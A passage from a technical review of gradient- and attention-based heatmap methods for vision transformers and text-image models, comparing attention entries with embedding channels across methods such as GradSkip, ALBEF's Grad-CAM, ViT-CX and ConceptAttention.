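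Leem and Seo compared the method with rollout and Transformer Attribution on ImageNet, PASCAL VOC 2012 and a set of bird photographs. They report that it had the best localization on most measures. They also tested its faithfulness by removing pixels. Because the method changes the blocks, the weighting and the softmax together, its gains don't show which change was responsible or whether attention was a better source than embeddings.

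### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

All these methods assume that attention entries carry information about why a model made its prediction. The best-known challenge to this assumption came from language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that process words in sequence and combine them with an attention layer. They found that attention weights often correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

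In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, without checking whether a trained network would produce them. They instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. A simpler model that used the new weights on its input words did worse than it did with the original weights. They also argued that a model can have several valid explanations, so finding an alternative doesn't refute the first.

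Abnar and Zuidema took a middle position, arguing that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation but that attention can still offer plausible interpretations. The disagreement depends partly on what a heatmap is supposed to show.

Suppose a head attends to three patches with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and all three value vectors equal (1, 1). The head's output is (1, 1) whatever the weights are, so exchanging the first and last weights changes nothing. With a gradient of (1, 2) at the output, the scores are:

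| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the exchange | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| After the exchange | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gradient of the score before the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights applies to attention times gradient as much as to raw attention, since both maps reverse while the output stays the same. The maps still correctly show how much each patch supplied to this output, but not how the output would change if the head attended elsewhere. The gradient before the softmax measures that change, and it is zero for every patch.

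The argument from weak correlations applies to fewer methods. It counts against raw attention and rollout, which measure importance by the size of the weights. It also counts against Grad-CAM with heads as channels, because within each head the patches keep the order of their attention weights or its exact reverse. GenAtt and Attention Guided CAM can change that order by giving each entry its own gradient, so a weak correlation for raw weights doesn't show how well these two methods work.

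Neither argument applies to using attention to describe how a head works, such as which tokens it draws on. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cites studies that found heads specialized in particular grammatical relations. A researcher can show that a head connects verbs to their subjects without claiming that its weights rank the words by importance to the final prediction.

Later evidence from transformers mostly supports the narrow version of Jain and Wallace's claim. In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the correlation between raw attention and the effect of removing words was below 0.3 in every layer but the first, and slightly negative in the third and fourth. Brocki and Chung found a correlation of 0.10 for removing image patches. Raw attention still did better than pooled Grad-CAM on all three ImageNet measures, so it can be useful for finding objects despite its low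 correlations with single removals.

### Gradient-skipping relevance propagation

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mainly questioned the rules for combining attention with other signals. Cui, Fan and Chen challenged the habit of clipping negative scores, and You and colleagues found that passing relevance through the softmax can move the scores away from measured effects. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, from July 2026, addresses two other fixed rules: equal weights for all heads and a constant share for the residual connection. The "skip" in the method's name, GradSkip, refers to skip connections, another name for residual connections, and the method doesn't skip gradients.

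GradSkip records the attention matrices, the block outputs and the gradients at those outputs. It first rescales the gradients so that their overall size is the same in every layer. For each patch in the last layer, it then multiplies the absolute values of the output and its gradient and sums over channels to get an initial relevance, which it passes backward.

GradSkip weights each head by a mix of two measures, in adjustable proportions. The first sums the head's attention entries, each multiplied by the gradient length of the token that receives the attention. The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero for uniform attention and approaches one when a few entries hold nearly all the attention. For three entries of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1/3. GradSkip reports that either measure alone performed worse.

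The method then builds a matrix from the weighted heads. It also multiplies the entry for tokens *i* and *j* by the gradient length of token *i* and the embedding length of token *j*. GradSkip divides each row by its sum, which cancels the gradient length because it is the same factor throughout row *i*. The resulting matrix is attention weighted by head and by embedding length, so the gradient affects it only through the head weights.

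To split relevance between attention and the residual connection, GradSkip compares a block's output with its input:

attention share = Σ|∇O · O| / (Σ|∇O · O| + Σ|∇O · O′|)

O is the block's output, O′ is its input, and the sums run over patches and channels. Both O and O′ are multiplied by ∇O, the gradient at the block's output. The attention share adapts to the image, unlike rollout's fixed half. However, O includes O′ because of the residual connection. If a block changes nothing, O equals O′ and the attention share is 1/2, although all the content came through the residual connection. If a block doubles every embedding, the share rises only to 2/3.

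In a standard ViT with a class token, the patch outputs of the last block have zero gradient, so the formula for initial relevance divides zero by zero. Software for ViT-B/16 would therefore have to start from an earlier tensor. The formula works as written for models that average their patch tokens.

GradSkip uses gradient magnitudes in all these steps, which makes its scores less specific to a class than GenAtt's. If a classifier has two classes and the gradient target is the probability, the gradients for the two classes differ only in sign, so GradSkip computes the same initial relevance, head weights and attention shares for both. GenAtt keeps the signs until it has multiplied attention by the gradient, so it can give the two classes different maps.

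In tests on ImageNet and BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, GradSkip had the best faithfulness results among the methods compared. It used about 69 billion arithmetic operations per classification, less than a fourteenth of what the best earlier methods used. Its pointing-game results were competitive but not clearly better. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, its mean overlap was about 54% higher in relative terms than the second-best method's.

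GradSkip is only partly an attention-map method. It uses attention entries to move relevance between tokens, but it takes the initial scores and the residual shares from embedding channels. Its results therefore can't show that attention is the better tensor to read. They suggest that the choice between the two may matter less than how a method combines them.

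## Grad-CAM on cross-attention between text and image

In self-attention, tokens collect information from tokens in the same sequence. Many models that match text with images also use cross-attention, in which the words supply the queries and the image patches supply the keys and values, so each word collects information from the patches. This limits the choice of tensor for Grad-CAM, because most tensors in a cross-attention block have no image axis.

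### Which tensors keep an image axis

Consider a caption of 8 tokens and an image of 384 by 384 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, a ViT turns the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens plus a class token. If the cross-attention layer has 12 heads with 64 channels each, its tensors have these shapes:

| Tensor | Shape | What the rows stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized image tokens | 577 × 768 | Image tokens |
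| Queries, per head | 8 × 64 | Words |
| Keys and values, per head | 577 × 64 each | Image tokens |
| Attention matrix, per head | 8 × 577 | Words, with image tokens as columns |
| Attention times values, per head | 8 × 64 | Words |
| Outputs of the residual addition and the MLP | 8 × 768 | Words |

Multiplying attention by values sums over the 577 image tokens, which removes the image axis. The residual connection then adds the result to the word embeddings, and the MLP transforms each word separately. F3 to F6 therefore have no patch positions to reshape into a grid. Wall and colleagues conclude that the only remaining options are the attention entries (F2) and the normalized image tokens that enter the block (F1 on the image side). The keys and values also keep the image axis, but they are just linear maps of those tokens.

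Each word has its own row in the attention matrix, so an attention-map method can produce a separate heatmap for each word. An embedding-channel method gives one heatmap for the whole text, because the gradient at an image token already adds up the effects of all the words that attend to it.

Cross-attention also avoids the zero-gradient problem at the image encoder's output, because the final patch tokens supply its keys and values and can therefore affect the score. CLIP has no cross-attention, so CLIP-ES works inside the image encoder.

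### The two heatmaps of ALBEF

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, a model for tasks that combine images and text. Selvaraju was also first author on the original Grad-CAM paper. ALBEF has a 12-layer ViT-B/16 image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and a 6-layer multimodal encoder. In each layer of the multimodal encoder, the words first attend to one another and then to the image.

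ALBEF computes two scores for how well a text fits an image. The similarity score compares the class token of the image encoder with that of the text encoder, before the model combines the two inputs. The matching score comes from a small classifier that uses the text-side class token at the end of the multimodal encoder to label the pair "matched" or "not matched". Li and colleagues made a heatmap for each score.

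| | Similarity variant | Matching variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient target | Similarity score | Matching score |
| Tensor | Self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder | Cross-attention in the third layer of the multimodal encoder |
| Rows used | The image's class token | All text tokens |
| Averaged over | Heads | Heads and text tokens |

In the similarity variant, the text affects the heatmap only through the gradient. The image encoder computes its attention without access to the text, so "green shirt" and "man with head down" start from the same attention matrix. In the matching variant, both the attention and the gradient depend on the text. Li and colleagues found that this variant captured finer details, such as "larger" and "curled". They gave no formula for either variant, so it is unclear whether they averaged the gradients before multiplying.

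They tested both variants on RefCOCO+, a dataset with 141,564 descriptions of objects in 19,992 photographs. They fine-tuned ALBEF on images and descriptions without object locations, then used the heatmaps to choose among candidate boxes from an object detector. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. ARN and CCL are earlier methods that also use no object locations in training.

| Method | Validation | Test A | Test B |
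|---|---|---|---|
| ARN | 32.78 | 34.35 | 32.13 |
| CCL | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| ALBEF, similarity variant | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| ALBEF, matching variant | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

These were large gains in 2021, but they are little evidence about the choice of tensor, because both variants use attention entries and they differ in gradient target, layer and rows. Part of the lead over ARN and CCL comes from a stronger model, since the earlier methods used weaker text embeddings. ALBEF's pretraining data also included the test photographs, although Li and colleagues expected this to matter little because they were a tiny part of the 14 million training images. The third layer had the highest accuracy of the six on the validation set, so the validation result may be slightly too high.

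Li and colleagues also compared ALBEF's heatmaps with human behavior on 1,374 questions about images. In an earlier study, people had sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer the question. The rank correlation between the regions they chose and the heatmaps was 0.205. This is weak, since 1 would mean identical rankings, although Li and colleagues call it high. The comparison measures whether the heatmaps look reasonable to people, not whether they are faithful to the model.

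### The formula in Plug-and-Play VQA

Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, wrote out a formula for a heatmap of this kind. Their system answers questions about images with a language model that can process only text. Another model therefore writes captions, and the system needs to know which patches the captions should describe. It scores the patches with BLIP, a later model from the same company as ALBEF:

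relevanceᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ max(0, ∂s/∂Aʰⱼᵢ) · Aʰⱼᵢ

Here, s is BLIP's score for how well the question fits the image, H is the number of heads, and Aʰⱼᵢ is the attention that word *j* gives patch *i* in head *h*. The formula multiplies each attention entry by its gradient and drops negative gradients. GenAtt uses the same product, but this formula applies it to only one layer. Tiong and colleagues argue that many attention heads are redundant, so multiplying by the gradient filters out uninformative attention.

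Suppose a layer has one head, the text contains the words "dog" and "bed", and the image has three patches.

| | Dog patch | Bed patch | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from "dog" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for "dog" | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Attention from "bed" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for "bed" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Plug-and-Play relevance | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pooled weighting, summed over words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

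The dog patch gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from "dog" and 0.1 from "bed". With pooled weighting, each word's gradients average 1/3, so the map is a third of the summed attention, and the dog and bed patches tie. Without clipping, the Plug-and-Play scores would be 1.5, 0.4 and −0.3.

The system takes relevance scores from the eighth cross-attention layer and draws 20 patches at random, favoring the more relevant ones. It writes a caption from those patches and repeats the process until it has 100 captions. The table gives the accuracy of the answers on three question sets.

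| Patches used for the captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 58.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |
| Random patches | 58.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| Patches drawn by relevance | 62.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |

The relevance scores evidently identify patches that help answer the question. But the comparison doesn't include unweighted attention, so it doesn't show how much the gradient adds.

### Interpreting the heatmap for one word

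Keeping the words separate instead of summing over them gives one heatmap per word. The gradient target is the score for the whole caption, so the map for "dog" shows where attention from "dog" supports a match between that caption and the image. It should not be read as the model's evidence that the image contains a dog. A different caption containing "dog" can give a different map.

The word tokens have also exchanged information before they attend to the image. By ALBEF's third cross-attention layer, they have passed through nine self-attention layers, six in the text encoder and three in the multimodal encoder. The row for "white" may therefore partly represent "white bed", just as a deep patch token may contain information from other patches.

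A bright region doesn't show that the text is correct. If someone enters "cat" for a photograph of a dog, some attention entries will probably still have positive gradients. Software usually rescales a heatmap to a maximum of one, which makes even a map of tiny values look bright. Checking the matching score helps avoid mistaking a bright region for evidence that the text matches the image.

Wall and colleagues used BLIP and the caption "A dog on a white bed" to show how the heatmaps vary by word and layer. They took the gradient of the model's "matched" score and made a heatmap for every word in every cross-attention layer. The heatmaps highlighted different regions for different words. They tended to be more concentrated in intermediate layers, while in later layers the heatmaps for most words became diffuse or vanished. Although the example covers only one image, the fading in later layers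 follows from the architecture.

BLIP, like ALBEF, computes the matching score from a class token in the text. In each layer, the text tokens attend to one another before they attend to the image. Information that "dog" takes from the image in the last layer can't reach the class token, because no self-attention follows. The attention row of "dog" therefore has exactly zero gradient in that layer, just as patch rows do in the last block of a ViT. One layer earlier, the information can still reach the class token through the last layer's self-attention. Only the class token's row can affect the score without a later round of self-attention.

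The class-token weighting that Wall and colleagues describe for ViTs avoids blank maps here too. The class token's gradients set the head weights, which multiply the chosen word's attention row. In the last layer, the map for "dog" shows where "dog" attends in the heads that matter for the class token, and again doesn't measure influence on the score.

### Giving the main word more weight

Averaging over all words is a problem when a description mentions several objects. In "a man standing next to a young girl on a grassy hillside", the target is the man, but "girl" and "hillside" count as much as "man" in the average. In *Weakly Supervised Referring Image Segmentation with Intra Chunk and Inter Chunk Consistency*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already found that Grad-CAM maps for individual words miss important relationships in meaning.

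Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *IteRPrimE*, addressed the problem without further training. Their method applies entrywise weighting to ALBEF's cross-attention and drops negative gradients. Software first parses the description and keeps the class token and the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. It takes the leftmost noun phrase and treats the last noun in it as the main word. The method then strengthens the main word in two ways:

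- It repeats the main word's map once for every other token it has kept. With four other tokens, the main word's share of the average rises from 1/5 to 5/9.
- It subtracts the attention of the other tokens from the main word's attention, then multiplies the rescaled difference by the main word's gradient and by its map. This favors patches to which the main word attends more than the others do. Because the map already contains the gradient, the gradient enters twice.

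Wang and colleagues used the final heatmap to choose among 200 candidate object masks. They report the mean percentage overlap with the correct mask for several ways of combining the words.

| Combination of word maps | RefCOCO, test A | RefCOCOg, test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average over all tokens | 43.4 | 41.3 |
| Equal average over selected tokens | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Main word repeated | 46.5 | 45.7 |
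| Main word compared with the others | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Both changes | 46.5 | 45.8 |

Almost all of the gain comes from repeating the main word. The gain is larger on RefCOCOg, where descriptions average 8.4 words, than on RefCOCO, where they average 3.6. This fits the explanation that extra nouns cause the errors. *RefAM* (2025) offers related evidence in its example images, where filtering out stop words (common words such as "the") concentrates the attention heatmap on the target.

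IteRPrimE also repeats the calculation up to three times, each time blocking attention to the regions that were brightest before. This added 0.4 points on RefCOCO and 0.7 on RefCOCOg. Descriptions with position words such as "left" remained difficult. Their overlap on RefCOCO was 36.5, compared with 55.0 for the rest.

Across the three RefCOCO datasets, IteRPrimE averaged 42.9, slightly above the 42.5 of TAS, the best earlier method without task-specific training, though TAS did better on the long descriptions of RefCOCOg. On PhraseCut, which covers many more object categories, IteRPrimE scored 38.1 and the next-best method scored 29.4. The systems also differ in how they produce candidate masks, so the comparison of word weightings is better evidence about the heatmaps than these scores are.

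These tests measure localization. Summing the unclipped products of attention and gradient equally over words and heads approximates each patch's contribution to the matching score through that layer's values. Counting "man" several times, as the weighting does, helps locate the man, but the resulting map no longer describes how the model used the whole sentence.

Anyone reproducing the method also needs to work out which layer to use. Wang and colleagues say they used the eighth cross-attention layer, but ALBEF has only six. If they numbered the text encoder and multimodal encoder layers together, starting from zero, layer 8 is the third cross-attention layer, which Li and colleagues chose.

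### Image and text tokens in one sequence

Many current multimodal language models have no separate cross-attention and instead apply self-attention to a single sequence of image and text tokens. With 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, each head has a 606 by 606 attention matrix. The part with text tokens as rows and image tokens as columns is 30 by 576 and can take the place of the cross-attention matrix.

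*Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a similar part of the attention matrix in image-editing transformers. It turns a description into an instruction to remove the object, then combines the attention between the instruction and the image across words and blocks into a coarse map. It also measures how closely patches are related using the image-to-image part of the attention matrix, which a cross-attention matrix lacks.

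Attention entries mean something slightly different in a shared sequence than in cross-attention. In ALBEF, each word's attention to the image tokens sums to one. In a shared sequence, each word's attention is split between image and text tokens, and some tokens attract a lot of attention whatever their content (attention sinks). If 5% of one word's attention falls on the image and 50% of another's does, an average over the two words mostly reflects the second. Rescaling each word's map before averaging would hide this difference.

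*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that attention maps averaged over heads are poor at locating the objects a text describes, but that a small subset of heads gives precise maps. Its method uses these heads to locate objects without fine-tuning the model, and clearly outperformed earlier training-free methods. This supports Tiong and colleagues' view that many heads are uninformative, though the method selects heads instead of weighting entries by gradients. On their own, the selected maps show which patches the text attends to, but not whether those patches made the model's answer more likely.

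A gradient can help answer that question, but its target has to change. Most of these models produce text one token at a time and have no matching score, so a natural target is the score of one output token, such as "dog" in the answer "a dog on a bed". The Plug-and-Play formula then works as before and gives a separate map for each output token. DEX-AR's mixed results with clipping suggest that a method tuned on one model may not suit another.

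Gradients fade here too. The model computes the next token's score from the last position in the sequence, so in the last layer only that position's attention row has a gradient. For attention from the question's words, Grad-CAM has to use earlier layers. An answer token can also get image information indirectly, through question words that attended to the image in earlier layers, so low direct attention to the image doesn't mean the answer didn't depend on it.

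The argument from tensor shapes doesn't carry over to a shared sequence, where image tokens keep their own rows in every layer, so F1 and F3 to F6 all have an image axis again. Embedding-channel methods can therefore be used throughout the model, as in a ViT, although the image rows of F3 to F6 in the last layer have zero gradient.

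## Direct comparisons of embeddings with attention

The ViT-CX and ConceptAttention papers argue that embeddings make better heatmaps than attention, and both test their methods against attention-based ones. ViT-CX explains image classifiers, while ConceptAttention locates objects using the internal vectors of an image generator. Later studies have repeated the ConceptAttention comparison on other models, with mixed results.

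### How ViT-CX builds a heatmap

In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) objected to the common practice of explaining ViTs through the class token's attention. They argued that an attention weight measures how important a patch's embedding is to the class token but not what the embedding contains, and conjectured that the content would give better explanations. They also objected that methods that need a class token can't run on models such as Swin.

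For ViT-B/16, the method has five steps:

1. Take the patch embeddings from one block, usually the last, and fold each of the 768 channels into a 14 by 14 grid.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between zero and one. Each channel is now a mask.
3. Merge masks that are nearly the same by averaging them, which leaves 63 masks for a typical image.
4. Multiply the image by each mask, add noise to the darkened parts, and record the model's score for the class.
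5. Give each pixel the average score of the masks that cover it, weighted by how strongly each mask covers it.

The third step works because ViT channels look alike. The average cosine similarity between two masks is 0.92, whereas masks from a convolutional network vary much more. On DeiT-B, merging cut the time per image from 8.2 to 1.2 seconds with little effect on quality.

The noise in the fourth step corrects an error that Xie and colleagues found in a photograph of a goldfish. One mask kept the background and blacked out the fish, but the model still gave "goldfish" a score of 0.973, apparently because it recognized the black silhouette. With noise over the silhouette, the score fell to 0.005. The full formula also compensates for the effect of the noise itself:

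mask score = f(X · M + ε) + f(X) − f(X + ε), where ε = (1 − M)Z

Here, f is the class score, X the image, M the mask and Z random noise. For the goldfish, the noise alone lowered the unmasked image's class score by 0.007, from 0.998 to 0.991, so the mask's final score is 0.005 + 0.007 = 0.012.

The fifth step averages because a plain sum favors pixels that many masks cover. Suppose one mask covers pixel A and scores 0.98, while two masks cover pixel B and score 0.90 each. A sum gives 0.98 for A and 1.80 for B, but averaging ranks A first. The problem is common in ViTs, which can often recognize an object from any of several small parts. The average mask score was above 0.9 in about 21% of ImageNet validation images, where a plain sum would mostly show how many masks cover each pixel.

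Xie and colleagues describe the embeddings in one place as the output of the block and in another as the output of its attention module. Grad-CAM would return a blank map if applied at either point in the last block. ViT-CX avoids this because it uses the channels only to propose regions, then measures importance by changing pixels.

ViT-CX treats channels one by one, so its heatmap depends on the choice of embedding coordinates. Even reversing the sign of a channel would turn a mask with values 1, 0.5 and 0 into one with values 0, 0.5 and 1.

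### What the ViT-CX results compare

Xie and colleagues tested 12 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows part of their results for DeiT-B, including two altered versions of ViT-CX. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image, most important first, and measures how quickly the class score rises. TAM is related to GenAtt but accumulates gradients along a path instead of taking them at one point.

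| Method | Source of the regions or scores | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | Embedding channels | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.9% |
| ViT-CX without noise or averaging | Embedding channels | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.6% |
| ViT-CX with 5,000 random masks | Chance | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.1% |
| Score-CAM | Embedding channels | 0.439 | 0.576 | 50.1% |
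| TAM | Attention | 0.240 | 0.747 | 75.5% |
| GenAtt | Attention | 0.271 | 0.736 | 70.5% |
| Transformer Attribution | Attention | 0.286 | 0.717 | 70.5% |
| RISE | Chance | 0.366 | 0.759 | 71.8% |
| Occlusion | Sliding square | 0.380 | 0.801 | 59.5% |

ViT-CX had the best result on every measure, and it also led on ViT-B/16 and Swin. In 2023 this was strong evidence for the method as a whole but weak evidence for embeddings, because ViT-CX without the noise and the averaging did worse than all three attention methods on every measure. Score-CAM, which also turns embedding channels into masks but lacks both corrections, did worse than all three as well on every measure.

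The way a method measures importance also affects its test results. RISE and Occlusion use no tensor from inside the network, yet both did better than the attention methods on insertion. They have an advantage, shared by ViT-CX, because they change pixels and record the class score, as the insertion test does.

The comparison with random masks comes closest to isolating what the embeddings add. About 70 channel masks gave much better heatmaps than 5,000 random ones, so the channels clearly identify useful regions. Attention might also do this, but Xie and colleagues did not try it. The class token's attention rows in a 12-layer ViT would supply 144 masks, and the same merging, noise and averaging would work on them.

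ViT-CX also uses more computation than GenAtt, because it runs the model on dozens of altered images, while GenAtt needs one forward and one backward pass. The gap might be smaller if attention methods used as much computation, for example by averaging their maps over many noisy copies of the image.

### Concept tokens in a diffusion transformer

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. In recent diffusion transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), image and prompt tokens share one sequence. Attention heatmaps therefore exist only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the image.

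Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this problem with extra tokens that can read the image but not influence it:

1. The user lists some concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a token.
2. In every layer, the concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another. They use the same learned weights as the prompt tokens, so the method needs no training.
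3. The image and prompt tokens ignore the concept tokens, which leaves the image unchanged.
4. The score of a patch for a concept is the dot product of their two attention outputs, the vectors that each token collects by attending to others. A softmax then makes the concepts compete for each patch.
5. The final heatmap averages the scores over several layers.

Helbling and colleagues add noise to a photograph before applying the method, because the model takes noisy images as input. They found that a medium amount of noise worked best.

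ConceptAttention uses the attention outputs, which Wall and colleagues call F3, so it is an embedding-channel method. Rotating the channels doesn't change its dot product. It uses no gradient. Since the concept tokens can't affect the image, the heatmap shows how closely each patch resembles a concept, not how much the concept influenced the result.

### Attention outputs contain attention

Writing out the dot product shows that ConceptAttention uses more than embeddings. For one head, let aᵢⱼ be the attention that patch *i* gives token *j*, and let bₖ be the attention that the concept gives token *k*. The score is:

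oᵢ · o = Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ bₖ (vⱼ · vₖ)

Here oᵢ and o are the attention outputs of the patch and the concept. Each term multiplies two attention entries by the similarity of two value vectors. Comparing attention outputs with attention entries therefore compares a mixture of content and attention with attention alone. The value vectors from the same layer hold content without attention.

In a toy example, a dog patch has the value vector (2, 0), a grass patch has (0, 2), and the concept "dog" has (0, 1). The concept's attention weights are 0.8 for the dog patch and 0.1 each for the grass patch and itself, so its output is (1.6, 0.3). Each patch has a weight of 0.9 for itself and 0.1 for the other patch, so the output is (1.8, 0.2) for the dog patch and (0.2, 1.8) for the grass patch.

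| Score for "dog" | Dog patch | Grass patch |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of value vectors | 0 | 2 |
| Attention from the concept | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dot product of attention outputs | 2.94 | 0.86 |

The value vectors highlight the grass because different learned weights produce the values of text and image tokens, and nothing requires those values to align. After attention, the concept's output consists mostly of image values, so the model can compare it with vectors of the same kind.

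Helbling and colleagues compared the three tensors in Flux on ImageNet-Segmentation, whose photographs mostly show one object. They used two metrics, mean overlap (mIoU) and average precision (mAP). For mIoU, they made a mask of all patches that scored above the heatmap's mean and compared it with the object's outline. Average precision needs no cutoff and depends only on how the heatmap ranks the patches.

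| Tensor | Overlap, no softmax | Overlap, softmax over concepts | Precision, no softmax | Precision, softmax over concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 29.8 | 29.7 | 65.8 | 39.6 |
| Attention entries | 49.9 | 59.9 | 73.2 | 87.2 |
| Attention outputs | 65.0 | 71.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

With the softmax held fixed, attention outputs scored 11 to 15 points higher on overlap than attention entries, which scored 20 to 30 points higher than value vectors. The ablation therefore supports using attention and content together, but not content alone.

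A second ablation supports the same conclusion. The overlap fell from 71.0 to 62.0 when the concept tokens could attend only to the image, and to 34.9 when they could attend only to one another. Most of the method's success thus depends on the concepts' attention to the image.

It is unclear which tokens the first ablation used for its attention entries. Helbling and colleagues say it used concept vectors, but its result for attention entries is identical to that of their Flux baseline, which they say used words from the prompt. If the queries came from different tokens, the ablation changed the tokens as well as the tensor.

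### ConceptAttention against cross-attention maps

ConceptAttention also did better than Flux's cross-attention maps on PASCAL VOC, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. On 930 images with a single class, its overlap was 76.5, compared with 54.8 for cross-attention. Their average precision was almost the same, at 90.2 and 89.1.

A peaked heatmap can produce this pattern. Suppose a map gives three object patches the scores 10, 2 and 2, and three background patches a score of 1 each. Every object patch ranks above every background patch, but only one exceeds the mean of 2.8, so the mask covers a third of the object. Part of the lead in overlap may therefore come from the cutoff rather than from better information about where the object is.

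On images with several classes, Helbling and colleagues assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score. ConceptAttention reached an overlap of 51.4, compared with 27.0 for cross-attention. This test needs no cutoff, but it requires the scores of different concepts to be on the same scale, which average precision for one concept doesn't measure.

### Later uses of ConceptAttention

Some later work uses ConceptAttention as a component. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trains small networks to predict object outlines, depth and salient objects from the internal features of a frozen Flux model, and tests adding either cross-attention maps or ConceptAttention maps to those features. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap was 50.2 with no maps, 58.3 with cross-attention maps and 63.8 with ConceptAttention maps. For salient objects, adding ConceptAttention maps improved the results and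 adding cross-attention maps worsened them.

This comparison changes both the tensor and the text. The cross-attention maps average over all words in the prompt, including articles and prepositions, while the ConceptAttention maps use chosen concepts such as "object" and "background". Akarken and colleagues attribute the improvement to querying specific concepts. Attention maps for the same concepts might have narrowed the gap.

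*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses ConceptAttention with a framework that measures how much the presence of one token changes another token's attribution score, averaged over different combinations of the remaining tokens. The framework can be applied to any attribution method, so it doesn't test which tensor is better, but it can be used to measure how far a ConceptAttention map depends on the other concepts in the list.

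### Results that favor attention

*RefAM* used the video generator Mochi to find an object in a video from a description, and attention entries did better than attention outputs. Both versions used the same words, the same averaging and the same procedure for turning the brightest point into a mask. Entries scored 57.6 and outputs 55.6 on a measure that combines overlap and boundary accuracy. The brightest point fell on the right object in 68.9% of cases with entries and 64.8% with outputs.

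This is close to a controlled test, but the lead of 4.1 percentage points is small, amounting to about ten of the dataset's 244 descriptions. The procedure also adds stop words to absorb surplus attention, a step designed for attention entries. The output version differs from ConceptAttention as Helbling and colleagues defined it, because it compares patches with the words' embeddings instead of with concept tokens that have attended to the image.

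*Seg4Diff* (2025) also uses attention entries, but takes them from image patches to words rather than from words to patches. It averages these entries over the heads of one layer and assigns each patch to the word with the highest average. Because the softmax is applied to each patch's row, a higher score for one word lowers the patch's attention to the others, much as a higher score for one concept lowers the others in ConceptAttention's final softmax. An ordinary map of a word's attention to the image lacks this tradeoff between words.

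*Seg4Diff* also gives evidence that these attention entries affect the generated image. Blurring them in certain layers caused clear mismatches between the image and the prompt, while blurring them in other layers changed little. The same test can't be applied to concept tokens, since the image doesn't depend on them.

*AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests all three kinds of map on the same two models, SD3 and SD3.5. It also introduces a dataset of 1,272 images that contain two or three similar objects, such as an apple, a tomato and an orange. Each cell gives the overlap first, then the average precision. For the similar objects, both measures ignore the background.

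| Images and model | Cross-attention | Seg4Diff | ConceptAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation, SD3 | 67.9 / 86.8 | 69.7 / 83.8 | 68.8 / 85.5 |
| ImageNet-Segmentation, SD3.5 | 62.0 / 89.4 | 66.0 / 83.3 | 72.0 / 88.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, one class, SD3 | 68.8 / 92.2 | 70.0 / 87.3 | 72.0 / 88.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, one class, SD3.5 | 58.0 / 92.4 | 67.9 / 87.4 | 71.6 / 92.2 |
| Similar objects, SD3 | 33.9 / 83.7 | 44.6 / 82.1 | 38.2 / 80.6 |
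| Similar objects, SD3.5 | 28.4 / 88.1 | 46.6 / 84.2 | 40.0 / 88.7 |

ConceptAttention has higher overlap than plain cross-attention in every row, but cross-attention has higher precision in all but the last. The lead in overlap depends heavily on the model. It is less than one point with SD3 on ImageNet-Segmentation, compared with 11 points with Flux. Two rows give the same ConceptAttention results, 72.0 and 88.5, so one of them may contain a copying error.

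Seg4Diff separates similar objects best as measured by overlap, and its maps also put the smallest share of their total score on the wrong object. Zhang and Zhang offer a likely explanation for why attention outputs separate similar objects less well. Image patches from an apple and a tomato hold similar content, but they attend to different parts of the image. In their measurements, the average cosine similarity between two patches' attention outputs was 0.79 within one object and 0.67 between two similar objects. For the patches' rows of attention to other patches, the averages were 0.22 and 0.05.

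*MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che et al., 2026) compared ConceptAttention with Seg4Diff on six segmentation datasets. Each method had higher overlap on three datasets, and Seg4Diff had higher precision on all six. The largest gap was on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Seg4Diff reached an overlap of 35.0 there, and ConceptAttention reached 22.2. ConceptAttention ran on Flux and Seg4Diff ran on SD3, so the gap could come from the models rather than the methods.

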